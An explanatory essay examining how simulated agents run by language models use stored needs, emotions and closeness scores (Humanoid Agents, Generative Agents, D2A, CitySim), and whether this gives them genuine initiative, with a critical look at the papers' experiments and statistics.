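# Built-in needs, emotions and drives in simulated agents, and whether they make the agents act on their own

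## What it means for a simulated agent to act without being told

A simulated agent is a character in a computer-run world whose actions a program chooses. In much recent work that program is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some designers also give their characters stored numbers for hunger, tiredness, mood or friendship, so that a character's day can depart from its plan. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) gives the example of an unplanned nap, as an illustration of what its design makes possible rather than an event from a run. The paper doesn't name the napper, so this paragraph uses John Lin, one of the characters it simulated, who keeps shop at the Willow Market and Pharmacy. His plan for the day puts bedtime at midnight. Suppose he stops work at three in the afternoon and takes a nap, though neither the plan nor any person told him to. The only change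 is in a stored number called energy, which was 10 out of 10 in the morning and has fallen by about a point an hour.

Was the nap his own idea? To answer that, one has to know how the machinery works.

### The simulation loop

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, which is called the prompt. A prompt may contain a question, a description of a person, a list of recent events, or all of these, and the model's reply is its continuation. The model computes nothing between prompts. It has no clock, and it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next unless a person or another program puts the earlier material into the new prompt.

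*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) wrapped the model in a much more ordinary program, a simulation loop, to produce characters who live through a whole day. The loop moves time forward and calls the model for each character at each step. The 25 inhabitants of its small town, Smallville, were all run by the version of ChatGPT then available. Each began as one paragraph of description, which the program split at the semicolons into separate memories. John Lin, the character Wang and colleagues borrowed, started out there as a shopkeeper who loves to help people, with a wife, Mei, and a son, Eddy, who studies music.

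One pass of the loop begins with observation. The server that holds the state of the town sends each agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range, and the program files these as plain sentences in a dated list, the memory stream. The list soon outgrows what a prompt can hold, so the program scores every memory and keeps the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance

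The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave the memory when it was new (2 for cleaning up the room, 8 for asking a crush out on a date). Relevance measures the similarity between two lists of numbers, one representing the memory's text and the other the current situation. When enough important events have accumulated, which happens two or three times a day, the program also has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories and stores them in the same stream.

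Next, the program gives the language model the character's description and a summary of the previous day, and asks it to plan the new day in five to eight broad chunks. Further prompts break these into hours and then into pieces of five to fifteen minutes. Without a plan, the characters repeat themselves. Park and colleagues give the example of a student named Klaus, who would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one if the model were prompted afresh at each moment. The character then carries out the current piece of the plan, the program updates the state of the town, and the loop starts over.

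The program can also change an agent's plan at each step. Suppose John Lin's latest observation is that his son Eddy is taking a short walk. The program writes a prompt that gives the time, notes that John is home early from work, adds what his memory stream holds about Eddy, and ends with the question of whether John should react and how. The model's output suggests that he could ask about Eddy's composition project, so the program rewrites John's plan and has the model produce his opening line. On screen, John seems to start the conversation unprompted, but the log shows that the model was responding to the program's question. In a footnote, Park and colleagues call their own talk of agents doing things and going places a shorthand, and add that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency".

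*Humanoid Agents* keeps the loop and adds numbers for needs such as energy. The loop runs every fifteen minutes from six in the morning until midnight, or 72 times a simulated day. When energy is low enough, the program converts the number to the word "tired", puts that word in a prompt with the rest of the day's plan, and has the model decide whether to change the plan. A low number has no effect on the agent John Lin until the loop calls the model.

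### Three questions inside the word "initiative"

People who say that an agent acted on its own initiative may be answering any of three questions: what started the agent at this moment, what selected the activity, or where the goal behind it came from. In a person the answers tend to be linked, which is probably why we use one word for all three. In a simulated agent they are separate, and the nap has a different answer to each question.

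The program's loop started the agent's nap. When the clock reached the next quarter-hour, at three o'clock, the program checked the agent's energy number, found it low, and sent the model a prompt. The nap was self-initiated only in the limited sense that no person asked for it at that moment, since the model was still responding to a request from another piece of software.

The model selected the activity. Wang and colleagues wrote no rule that sends a tired shopkeeper to bed. The prompt supplied a word and a plan, and a coffee or a short sit-down would have addressed the tiredness as well as a nap. Their hunger example leaves similar room for choice, since a very hungry agent whose next meal is three hours away can have a snack and carry on with what it was doing.

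The goal came partly from the three designers, who decided that there would be an energy number, that it would fall, and that rest would raise it. They also tuned the rates of decline so that the needs "can adequately influence agent behavior". The model supplied the link between being tired and resting, which it learned from human writing, since the prompt contains "tired" but no order to rest.

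In other Smallville episodes, the user and the model supply different parts of the behavior. The best known is a Valentine's Day party. A user gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold it, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the café, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and five agents turned up at the right hour. The model selected more here than it does in the nap, but a user had typed in the goal. If that makes the party the user's idea, it is unclear why typing in a number doesn't make the nap the designers' idea. A user can also change the state of Isabella's stove to "burning", and at the next step she turns it off and makes her breakfast again. Here the user supplied the trigger, but nobody wrote down the goal of not burning breakfast, which seems to have come from the model.

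The same questions apply to software that people use for real errands, such as OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model as a standing personal assistant with access to its owner's messaging accounts. The assistant can send a message that its owner did not ask for, which can make it seem to have been thinking in the background. The manual page for this feature, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, describes a timer. Every 30 minutes by default (an hour under some login settings), the program sends the model a fixed prompt, formatted as a user message, that tells it to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a code word and the program discards the reply. The chat history hides the timer's prompts, so an owner who looks back sees the unrequested message but not the prompt that produced it.

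In early 2026, Moltbook, a discussion forum open only to AI agents, filled within days with posts about machine consciousness and a new religion, and many onlookers thought the posts were spontaneous. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reasoned that an agent woken by a timer should post at regular intervals, while an agent prompted by its owner should not. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The 54.8% figure is the less reliable of the two. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts regular timing as good evidence of automation but points out that an automated agent can also post irregularly because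 another agent mentions it, it retries after an error or a laptop shuts down.

Li calls an agent "autonomous" if a timer started it rather than a person, so even the firm figure shows only what started the agent. A person may still have written everything else. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the same forum, notes that files written by the owners specify what an agent believes, which topics it takes up and how it posts, though some owners leave more latitude than others. A Moltbook agent that posts exactly every four hours can therefore still get all its goals from its owner.

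### Needs, drives and homeostasis

The idea behind the energy number comes from psychology, which distinguishes needs from drives. Intropsych's *hulls theory*, an online psychology text, defines a need as a biological requirement and a drive as the state of arousal that results when the requirement goes unmet. Both ideas rest on homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target by correcting departures from it. The body does this for its temperature and for the water, salt and sugar in the blood, much as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room. Designers of simulated agents combine these ideas in what can be called a drive variable, a stored number for a need such as food, rest or company, which changes over time and influences what the agent does.

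Researchers who give agents built-in needs most often cite Abraham Maslow. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) sorted human needs into five groups (physiological needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, which is the wish to become everything one can be) and held that the earlier ones take priority. In his account, a starving man cares only about food, but once he has eaten, hunger stops driving his behaviour and other wants gradually emerge. Wang and colleagues cite Maslow for the idea that people have needs they must meet to survive, and they represent their agents' needs with five numbers, for fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy.

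In "A Theory of Human Motivation", Maslow rejects hunger as the model for motivation in general because drives with a definite place in the body are the exception, and he states that "lists of drives will get us nowhere". He holds that a typical act serves several needs together. He also notes that nobody had yet shown sleepiness to be homeostatic, which is a problem for treating an agent's nap as a homeostatic response. According to an Illinois State University profile of Maslow, his theory has been highly influential for over seventy years despite very limited empirical support. A drive variable can still work as a mechanism, but giving it one of Maslow's labels does not bring a simulated character closer to human motivation.

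In its mechanics the energy number looks more like the work of Clark Hull, a Yale psychologist who wanted to derive the behaviour of mammals from equations, and whom Wang and colleagues do not cite. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, restated a theory he had published six years before. At its centre is a product:

reaction potential = D × V × K × J × H

D is drive, V reflects the intensity of the signal that sets off the response, K the size of the reward, J the delay before it arrives, and H the strength of the habit. Because the terms multiply, a perfectly trained rat with no drive does nothing. Hunger drive rises with time since food, roughly in a straight line for the first three hours, and peaks at about 59 hours. It then falls as the animal weakens, and at about 100 hours it reaches the reaction threshold, the level that reaction potential must exceed for any response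 to occur.

*Humanoid Agents* gives its agents deficits that grow with time and must cross a threshold before they have any effect. It leaves out Hull's account of learning, in which a response gets stronger whenever it is accompanied by a fall in the need. John Lin's nap restores some energy but doesn't strengthen his tendency to nap when tired. It can affect what he does on the next tired afternoon only through any sentences about it that remain in his memory stream.

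### Why the answer matters

Researchers have long treated unprompted action as one way to distinguish an agent from a tool. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed "pro-activeness" among an agent's properties and explained it as goal-directed behaviour by "taking the initiative". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a formal definition to keep the word "agent" from covering all software. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It holds that a thermostat that reacts and a model that responds both fall short of agency in the stronger sense, which begins when a system organises its action around an aim, and that proactive behaviour means more than waiting for direct instruction.

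By that test, even Smallville is hard to classify. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) counts Park and colleagues' framework among systems that remain mostly reactive, because a developer formulates the task. Wang and colleagues describe *Generative Agents* as the only work they know of that models daily life instead of the pursuit of an externally defined goal. *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Park on agents that "act like a human on their own", a few months after the footnote that disclaimed genuine agency. These descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because people built the town but did not tell John Lin, one of its agents, to eat breakfast. The label still matters, because someone who mistakes an agent's spam or manipulation for its own initiative may never look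 for the owner who configured it. *When Agents Talk* warns against this mistake.

There are three main positions on what a drive variable adds, though all three can accept the same account of how the simulated agent John Lin came to be asleep at three in the afternoon. The first is that a built-in source of goals is enough, because an agent whose own motives generate its goals has motivational autonomy, and not just the executive autonomy to choose the means to somebody else's end. Opponents of this view reply that a drive set by hand is still the designer's instruction, such as a standing order to rest, written as a number. The third position is that this kind of initiative is so easy to build, and so easy for observers to over-read, that unprompted activity is weak evidence of anything further.

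## How Humanoid Agents turns hunger, mood and closeness into action

Wang and colleagues thought that the Smallville characters planned too much. Most people change what they're doing when they get hungry or annoyed, rather than following a schedule written in advance to the quarter-hour. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, effortless thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and Wang and colleagues saw too little System 1 in the Smallville agents. Their own system, Humanoid Agents, represents System 1 with stored values: five needs, one emotion, and a closeness score for each acquaintance. But an agent reacts to hunger through a written question and a written answer, which is about as deliberate as a language model's processing gets, so the System 1 label fits only loosely.

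### Five numbers that fall by chance

Each need runs from 0 (not met at all) to 10 (fully met). Energy starts at 10, as for someone who has just got up, and the other four start at 5. Every 15 minutes, the program checks whether the agent's activity satisfied the need. It adds a point if so, and otherwise takes one off with a fixed probability. For fullness that probability is 0.05, according to Humanoids-org's *HumanoidAgents*, a copy of the project's code page, so fullness loses one point every 20 steps, or five hours, on average.

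| Need | Start | Average fall in 5 hours | Average time to reach 3 | Word for the lack | What restores a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fullness | 5 | 1 | 10 hours | hungry | eating |
| Health | 5 | 1 | 10 hours | unwell | improving one's own physical health |
| Social contact | 5 | 4 | 2.5 hours | lonely | dealing with other people |
| Fun | 5 | 4 | 2.5 hours | bored | doing something enjoyable |
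| Energy | 10 | 5 | 7 hours | tired | resting or taking a break |

The fourth column matters most, because 3 is the threshold at which a need begins to affect the plan. The times follow from the published rates, on the assumption that the agent does nothing to satisfy the need:

hours to threshold = (start − 3) ÷ points lost per hour

Without rest, an agent's energy lasts (10 − 3) ÷ 1, or 7 hours, so an agent who gets up at six becomes tired at about one in the afternoon. Company falls by 0.8 points an hour, so the same agent, left alone, is lonely by half past eight in the morning. Fullness falls by only 0.2 points an hour, so an agent who skips breakfast and lunch becomes hungry at around four.

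Those are averages, and the time fullness takes to drop two points, at a 0.05 chance per step, has a standard deviation of almost seven hours. An agent that eats nothing all day has about a one-in-three chance of being hungry by noon, and about a one-in-eight chance of reaching midnight without ever counting as hungry. A person's hunger after a day without food would not depend on chance in this way. Energy varies less, with a standard deviation of a little over two hours.

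Wang and colleagues tuned the rates of decline so that the needs would influence behaviour, taking into account how quickly the agents' ordinary activities topped up each need. They give no physiological reason why agents should run short of company four times as fast as food. Because some influence on behaviour is built in, the experiments are more useful for showing which needs have an influence, and how large it is, than for showing that needs can have one. The rates are the same for every character, though Wang and colleagues mention plans to let extroverts get lonely faster.

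The needs are easy to change. In the settings file that Humanoids-org describes, each need has six short entries: a name, a starting value, an adjective for the lack of it, the activity that restores it, the chance that it declines at each step, and a line of explanation. A user could add thirst, for example, without changing the rest of the program.

### From a number to a changed plan

Each need is scored from 0 to 10, and the prompt mentions it only when the score is 3 or below. An agent with a fullness score of 3 is described as "slightly hungry", with 2 as "hungry", with 1 as "very hungry" and with 0 as "extremely hungry".

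At the published rates, John Lin's energy falls from 10 at six in the morning to about 4 by noon, when he takes a quarter-hour break and regains a point. At about a quarter past two it reaches 3, and the program adds "slightly tired" to the prompt that asks whether John should change his plan and, if so, how, in one sentence. Suppose the model answers no. John goes on serving customers, and the program repeats the question at each step. At around three his energy drops to 2, the phrase becomes "tired", and this time the model answers that he should take a nap. Another prompt combines that answer with the old plan, and the model writes a new plan for the rest of the day.

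When the number crosses the threshold, the program only sends the model a question, and the answer can be no every time. Any pressure from the need comes from repeating the question four times an hour for as long as the number stays low.

Once John is asleep, the program prompts the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether his activity involves resting or having a break. If the answer is yes, his energy rises from 2 to 3 in the first quarter-hour, which still makes him slightly tired. After the second quarter-hour it reaches 4, and the prompts no longer mention tiredness. If he sleeps for a full hour, he wakes with 6 points, enough for about three hours of work before tiredness returns to the prompts.

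One activity can satisfy several needs at once. Lunch with friends may earn a point each for food, company and fun. The system decides each point by asking a question that contains only a description of the activity, which matters because the agents plan independently. In an example from Wang and colleagues, John plans to watch a film with his son Eddy at eight, while Eddy is on the phone to friends. John would presumably still get his point for company, since the description mentions Eddy.

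### Mood and closeness

An agent's emotion is one of seven labels (neutral, happy, sad, angry, afraid, surprised or disgusted), with no measure of strength, and the agent starts the day neutral. After an activity, the program has the model pick the label that the activity expresses. If the label isn't neutral, the program puts it into the same kind of prompt it uses for a low need, with the same question about changing the plan. An angry agent might then go for a run or meditate. Happiness triggers this question just as anger does.

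Closeness runs from 0 to 30 and affects only conversations. The program describes two agents as distant below 5, rather close from 5 to 9, close from 10 to 14, and very close from 15 upwards, so the upper half of the scale all produces the same wording. The default starting value is 5, but in the two worlds with characters from television comedies, pairs start between 1 and 5, depending on how well they know each other when the series begins. When two agents are in the same place, the program uses the model to determine whether one of them wants to talk and about what, and the prompt can include a sentence such as "John Lin is feeling close to Eddy Lin". The conversation ends when one of them doesn't reply or after ten turns, a limit that Wang and colleagues imposed because ChatGPT 3.5 could process only 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. The program then uses the model to determine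 whether each agent enjoyed the conversation, adding a point of closeness if so and removing one if not. A pair that starts at 5 needs five enjoyable conversations before the wording changes to "close".

Needs, emotions and closeness make up a small part of the prompt when the model writes a line of dialogue. In *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) added these states from Humanoid Agents to twenty Smallville conversations and counted the words. The states averaged about 20 words per prompt, or 1% of the whole, while memories took up about 1,300. They then had a small open model, Llama 3, generate each conversation ten times to see how much the versions varied. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 54.6% with the states in the prompt and 53.5% without them. This test measures variety in speech, and it probably understates how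 much a need can affect a plan, because the question in the planning prompt is about the need.

### Who decides that a need is met

The whole mechanism depends on the yes-or-no judgement, since a need wrongly counted as satisfied won't fall to 3. Wang and colleagues tested this judgement on one simulated day of the Lin family, in which John and Eddy performed 144 quarter-hour activities between them. Three volunteers, each working alone from the same instructions as the model, labelled every activity for each need and for emotion, and Wang and colleagues compared the majority vote with the model's answers. They did the same for enjoyment of conversations, using 30 cases.

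The volunteers mostly agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.8 for every need and for emotion. The model's micro-F1 score, in effect the share of cases where it matched the volunteers' majority, was 0.97 for food, 0.86 for energy and 0.84 for emotion. Its score of 0.90 for enjoyment of conversations is harder to interpret because the volunteers' agreement on that was only 0.56.

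The scores for health, company and fun were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.66, and most of the errors were activities the model labelled as beneficial when the volunteers did not. The model labelled 34% of activities as improving the agent's health, compared with 4.9% for the volunteers. That is about 49 activities against 7, so at least 42 of the model's 49 labels were wrong. The shares were 44.4% and 10.4% for fun, and 47.2% and 24.3% for company. Some of the health errors came from John's job as a pharmacist, because the model counted handing medicine to customers as good for his own health. It also counted helping regular customers as fun and checking the inventory as social contact.

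Applying the decay rule to these shares shows how much the errors could affect the agents' behavior. By the volunteers' count, John and Eddy each had about seven or eight enjoyable quarter-hours in the day. Those would add seven or eight points of fun, while decay would remove about thirteen over the remaining steps, so both agents should have ended up bored and started looking for something to do. By the model's count, each had 32 enjoyable quarter-hours and lost only about eight points, which would push fun to its maximum. This calculation uses averages and ignores that a bored agent would seek out fun. But it suggests that the drive for fun had almost no effect in the Lin household, because the model too readily classed stocktaking as enjoyable. Wang and colleagues expect a model with more common sense to make fewer such mistakes.

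### Starting the day at zero

To measure how needs affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues set one need to zero for every character at the start of a day and counted the time each one spent on activities that satisfy it. They compared this with a day that started at the normal values. The eight characters were John and Eddy Lin, three from the television comedy *Friends*, and three from *The Big Bang Theory*. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the descriptions of the six television characters, using facts from before each show's first episode.

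| Need set to zero | Average change in time spent on it | Lowest and highest of the eight | Average hours in a normal day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +156% | +53% to +240% | 2.75 |
| Energy | +56% | −39% to +153% | 5.75 |
| Fullness | +35% | −45% to +112% | 2.75 |
| Social contact | +12% | −15% to +34% | 8.75 |
| Fun | −9% | −26% to +12% | 11 |

Agents that woke up extremely unwell typically looked for medical help, and tired agents rested more. Wang and colleagues think the order of the first three rows supports the importance of these needs, because Maslow counted them among the basic needs that people must satisfy first.

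The percentages are weak support for that reading. A normal day contains 2.75 hours of eating and 8.75 hours of company, so a 35% rise in the first and a 12% rise in the second both come to roughly one extra hour. The rules would also lead us to expect about an hour, because a need at zero reaches 4 after four satisfying quarter-hours, and the program then stops mentioning it. The agents already spent about half of their 18 waking hours in company and even more having fun, so those two needs would have reached 4 early in the day whatever the model decided. Wang and colleagues explain the weak results on company and fun in much the same way, and add that work then took priority, as it did for Penny of *The Big Bang Theory*, who had shifts at the Cheesecake Factory.

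Health is the exception, because a 156% increase on 2.75 hours is more than four extra hours, far more than the number needed to recover. The most likely reason is that a change of plan covers the rest of the day. Once the model is told that an agent is "extremely unwell", it may schedule a doctor, a rest and a light walk, and the agent keeps to them even after the number has recovered. But health is also one of the needs for which the model badly misjudged which activities counted. The paper describes no separate judge for this experiment, so the totals presumably come from the same yes-or-no question, which the model answered "yes" too readily. The size of the increase is therefore doubtful, though its direction is believable because all eight characters moved the same way.

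The individual results are odder than the averages. Rachel from *Friends*, extremely hungry at six in the morning, spent 45% less time eating than on her normal day. Leonard and Penny didn't change their eating at all. None of the three behaved like Maslow's starving man, who can think only of food. Sheldon started the day exhausted and rested 39% less than normal.

### Fixing the mood for a day

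The same experiment failed for emotions at first because they didn't last. Each emotion was a label with no scale, so it couldn't fade gradually, and an agent that woke up sad could become neutral as soon as it had washed its face. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped updating emotions, so that an agent labelled "angry" kept that label until midnight, and counted the 15-minute periods in which its activity expressed that emotion.

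Anger added 15 such quarter-hours on average, nearly four hours of the day. Sadness and fear added 10 each, disgust 4 and surprise 1. Happiness reduced the number of happy activities by 3 on average, but individual agents reacted in opposite ways. Penny had 16 more happy activities, while Joey, the *Friends* character who wants to be an actor, had 18 fewer and practised his craft instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that a happy agent is free to pursue longer-term goals.

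In the normal system a mood may last only one step, but when the emotion is frozen, the program can give the model the word "angry" at every step from morning to night. This is close to telling the model to write an angry person's day. The result shows that the model can do so, but gives little reason to think that moods redirect the agents in normal runs, particularly since Wang and colleagues report that agents in those runs typically did nothing that expressed sadness, anger, fear, disgust or surprise.

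Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, call this failure to carry a feeling forward "emotional amnesia" and treat it with decay. Their agents have three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control), and all three shrink towards zero with a half-life of 120 minutes:

emotion after *t* minutes = emotion now × 2^(−*t*/120)

The emotion caused by an insult halves in strength every two hours unless something else happens. Other language models, acting as judges, scored these agents about twice as high as plain Generative Agents for keeping a consistent emotional stance. However, the smallest model that Fu and colleagues compared in this way became less believable with emotions added, so the benefit depends on the model that acts on the emotion values.

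### Closeness and conversation

Wang and colleagues set the closeness of every pair of characters to 0, 5, 10 or 15 and measured the first five conversations in each world. Conversations were longest at the middle levels and shortest, or nearly shortest, at both ends. In the *Friends* world, the average length rose from 6.8 turns for distant pairs to 7.8 and then 8.2, before falling to 7.2 for very close pairs. In the Lins' world, it peaked earlier, at "rather close", with 7.25 turns compared with 5.4 for distant pairs. Wang and colleagues compare this with people, who make less polite conversation once they know each other very well.

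The differences are one or two turns, based on about five conversations per setting, and the ten-turn limit affects one of the results. "Close" pairs in the *Big Bang Theory* world averaged 9.8 turns, so the program must have cut off almost every conversation.

The results on tone rest on even less evidence. In both television worlds, the model rated between 97% and 100% of turns as positive, with lower shares among closer pairs. Wang and colleagues relate the decline to people feeling less need to flatter their close friends. Multiplying the average conversation length by the number of conversations gives the number of turns. The 97.4% in the *Friends* world is 38 positive turns out of 39, and the 98.0% for close pairs in the other world is 48 out of 49, so each drop below 100% in those two worlds comes from a single remark. The low figure of 88.9% for a distant John and Eddy, which Wang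 and colleagues link to strained relations between parents and children, is consistent with three turns out of 27 not being rated positive.

### Single runs and missing comparisons

Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, error bars or significance tests. Each percentage in the experiment on needs appears to compare one simulated day with another. Decay and the model's output are both random, so even two days with identical settings would differ, and Wang and colleagues don't measure by how much. Rachel's missing meals may be due only to this random variation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, list such randomness among the reasons why simulations run by language models are hard to validate and reproduce. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a study of a simulated technology forum,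 calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work and uses 30 runs that differ only in their random seeds.

The eight characters can roughly substitute for repeated runs. In a t-test, which checks whether an average could differ from zero by chance, the results for health and energy are significant at the conventional 5% level, but those for fullness, company and fun are not. The test slightly overstates the evidence, because characters who share a world affect one another and so aren't fully independent.

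Cost probably didn't prevent repeat runs. Humanoids-org says a simulated day with two or three agents costs $2 to $5 and takes 45 to 60 minutes to run. The experiment on needs tested six conditions in each of three worlds, for a total of 18 simulated days, so running it all ten times would have cost $360 to $900.

The results also come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old. *CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) ran Humanoid Agents on a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare its own simulator of Tokyo with earlier designs. The larger GPT-4o then rated how human the results looked on a scale from 1 to 5. For daily activities, Humanoid Agents scored 3.30 (standard deviation 0.31) and plain Generative Agents scored 3.11 (standard deviation 0.18). The needs, moods and closeness scores may have helped slightly, but the two ranges overlap so much that there may have been no effect.

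Bougie and Watanabe also removed five parts of CitySim, one at a time, to see what each contributed. CitySim has four needs and sets its own thresholds for them, and a pressing need can interrupt a plan. Removing the needs lowered the score for daily activities from 4.37 to 3.55, the largest drop of the five. They attribute this to agents no longer being able to interrupt or reorder their plans. This is better evidence that drive variables matter than anything in the original Humanoid Agents paper, but it comes from a different and more elaborate design. Bougie and Watanabe also acknowledge that the judge may favour the agents because it is closely related to the model behind them. The score measures how closely the agents' days resemble human ones, not whether they act on their own initiative.

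A changed plan may not lead to a sensible action, either. In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) examined AgentSociety, a later city simulator whose agents also have hunger and energy levels. They found that the program could choose a hungry agent's destination from every place on the map, so an agent that went out because it was hungry might arrive somewhere unrelated to food. The schedules still looked plausible, so researchers who judge a simulation by whether its characters seem believable could miss such a fault.

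For the question of initiative, the most serious gap is that Wang and colleagues did not run the simulation without the drive variables. The variables were switched on in both the zeroed days and the normal ones, so the experiment shows that a lower starting number can change the day, but not how many naps John Lin would have taken with no numbers at all. They also did not test a run in which his description included a sentence telling him to eat when hungry and rest when tired, or one in which the program put the word "tired" into a prompt at one o'clock every afternoon. If either had produced the same naps, the five numbers would have added little except irregular timing.

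## Later designs that let desires choose the activity

In Humanoid Agents, a low number can only interrupt a day that the program has already planned. D2A, short for Desire-driven Autonomous Agent, starts without a plan. Every activity, including the first one of the morning, begins from the gaps between what a character wants and what it has. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, present the design as an alternative to agents that depend on explicit instructions or external rewards. (This is a different group from Wang, Chiu and Chiu, who built Humanoid Agents.)

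### How D2A picks an activity

D2A stores a number from 0 to 10 for each of eleven desires, including food, company and cleanliness. Each desire also has a target, which the program derives from words describing the character's personality, so a sociable character can want more company than a shy one. Humanoid Agents, in contrast, used a threshold of 3 for every character. D2A's numbers fall by chance as simulated time passes, much as they do in Humanoid Agents.

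At each step, the model receives a verbal description of the desires and proposes three activities. It then predicts how each would affect the desires and chooses one. The activity takes place in a text-only world, and the program updates the desires based on the outcome before the next step.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measure how far an agent is from its targets with a single number:

dissatisfaction = sum over all desires of max(target − current value, 0)

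Suppose John Lin ran on D2A and had worked through lunch. His satiety is 2 against a target of 7, his company 6 against 9, and his cleanliness 8 against 6. The gaps are 5, 3 and 0, so his dissatisfaction is 8. Cleanliness counts as 0 and not as −2, which means that a very clean John can't offset his hunger by washing again. If the model proposes a meal, a chat with a neighbour and a shower, the meal looks best. It would lift satiety to 8 and leave a total of 3, while a chat worth two points of company would leave 6 and the shower would leave 8. (The numbers are only an illustration. In the published settings, the targets for company and cleanliness start above 7.)

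The formula gives five missing points of food the same weight as five missing points of company, whereas Maslow claimed that hunger comes first. Once every desire is at or above its target, no activity can improve the score until decay opens a new gap. A related body of theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, trains agents by rewarding them for closing such gaps. D2A involves no training, so its language model has to use descriptions of the desires and its general knowledge of people to link a low number to a sensible activity.

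D2A leaves more of the selection to the model than Humanoid Agents does. In the older system, John's nap was a change to his schedule that the model could reject. D2A has no schedule, so the model has to choose an activity at every step, even when no desire is pressing.

### What the D2A experiments compared

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested D2A against three other ways of running a character with a language model. ReAct has the model write out some reasoning before each action. BabyAGI keeps a to-do list and reorders it as tasks finish. LLMob plans a person's day from typical patterns of activity and the motives behind them.

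For the main comparison, GPT-4o looked at two sequences of activities at a time and picked the more human-like one. D2A very probably won, with win rates of 85% against ReAct, 72% against LLMob and 66% against BabyAGI. These figures assume that the axes of the published chart are the reverse of those described in its caption. Taken literally, the caption gives D2A win rates of 15%, 28% and 34%, which would make it the worst of the four. However, the paper's text treats D2A as the winner and its conclusions depend on that result. D2A also did better than ReAct in a household simulation that other researchers ran in 2026.

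Even an 85% win rate doesn't show that desires made D2A look more human than ReAct. D2A also differs from ReAct in considering three options and imagining their effects before it acts, and comparing options might make an agent look more human whatever criteria it used.

Two further tests address the question more directly because they track dissatisfaction during each run. ReAct was also prompted to satisfy its needs, but it could not see the stored values. This is nearly the comparison that Humanoid Agents lacked, with a character that is told to look after itself but has no drive variables to consult. D2A did better when the runs started from random desire values, but when they started from the values of an ordinary morning, it did not clearly beat the agents that never saw the values.

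The most likely explanation is that a language model can already predict what people do in the morning. They wash, eat breakfast and talk to whoever is in the house, and this routine happens to meet the needs people usually have at that hour. If a character wakes up well fed but filthy and lonely, the model can't predict that from the time of day and has to get it from the drive variables. If this is right, drive variables help when a character's state is unusual, and much less when the model would have predicted it anyway.

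The dissatisfaction scores also give D2A an advantage that the win rates don't. The same value system scores every agent, but only D2A can consult it before acting. A lower score shows that an agent is good at raising its own numbers in that system, but not necessarily that it has satisfied anything a person would recognise as a need. The pharmacist in Humanoid Agents, who gained health by handing medicine to customers, is a reason for caution.

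D2A's prompts explicitly tell the agent to satisfy its desires, whereas the prompt in Humanoid Agents only mentioned that John was tired and left open whether he should do anything about it. Wang, Chen and colleagues wanted to do without instructions, but D2A replaces specific ones, such as an instruction to make lunch, with a standing instruction to satisfy whichever desires are unmet.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran ablations, which change or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. They varied the verbal descriptions of the desires and the number of candidate activities, and tested adding a planning step. These experiments concern how best to use desires the agent already has. The ordinary-morning result is more informative about the value of having desires at all, and it is not very encouraging.

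### Needs in simulated cities

City simulators have adopted drive variables because their builders want thousands of characters to travel, eat and meet at plausible times, and cannot write a separate plan for each. AgentSociety, one of the best-known simulators, involved more than 10,000 agents, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025).

CitySim, the simulator of Tokyo by Bougie and Watanabe, combines a schedule with a method close to D2A. The program first schedules each agent's fixed duties, such as work and sleep, and then meals, hygiene and essential errands. Leisure time stays blank until the agent reaches it. In a single prompt, the model then proposes three activities, predicts how the agent would feel after each, and selects the one that should satisfy the agent most.

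Behind this lie four needs (food, energy, safety and company), each with a score between 0 and 1. The model sets the starting scores every morning from the character's circumstances, and they then fall at a steady rate:

score now = max(0, earlier score − rate × time passed)

In CitySim, a need becomes pressing at a score of 0.3 for food and energy, and 0.2 for safety and company. If several needs are pressing at once, the agent meets food first, then safety, energy and company. An agent with a food score of 0.25 and a company score of 0.05 therefore eats before it looks for a friend, even though it lacks company much more. D2A sums across needs, so it could favour finding the friend. CitySim's fixed order is closer to Maslow's hierarchy, but it ignores how large each lack is.

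When its level of company falls below the threshold, the agent uses its free time to look for someone to contact, and the model selects whom to approach and whether to meet or call. Humanoid Agents was meant to produce this kind of self-initiated activity, but here the activity can take the agent across a city.

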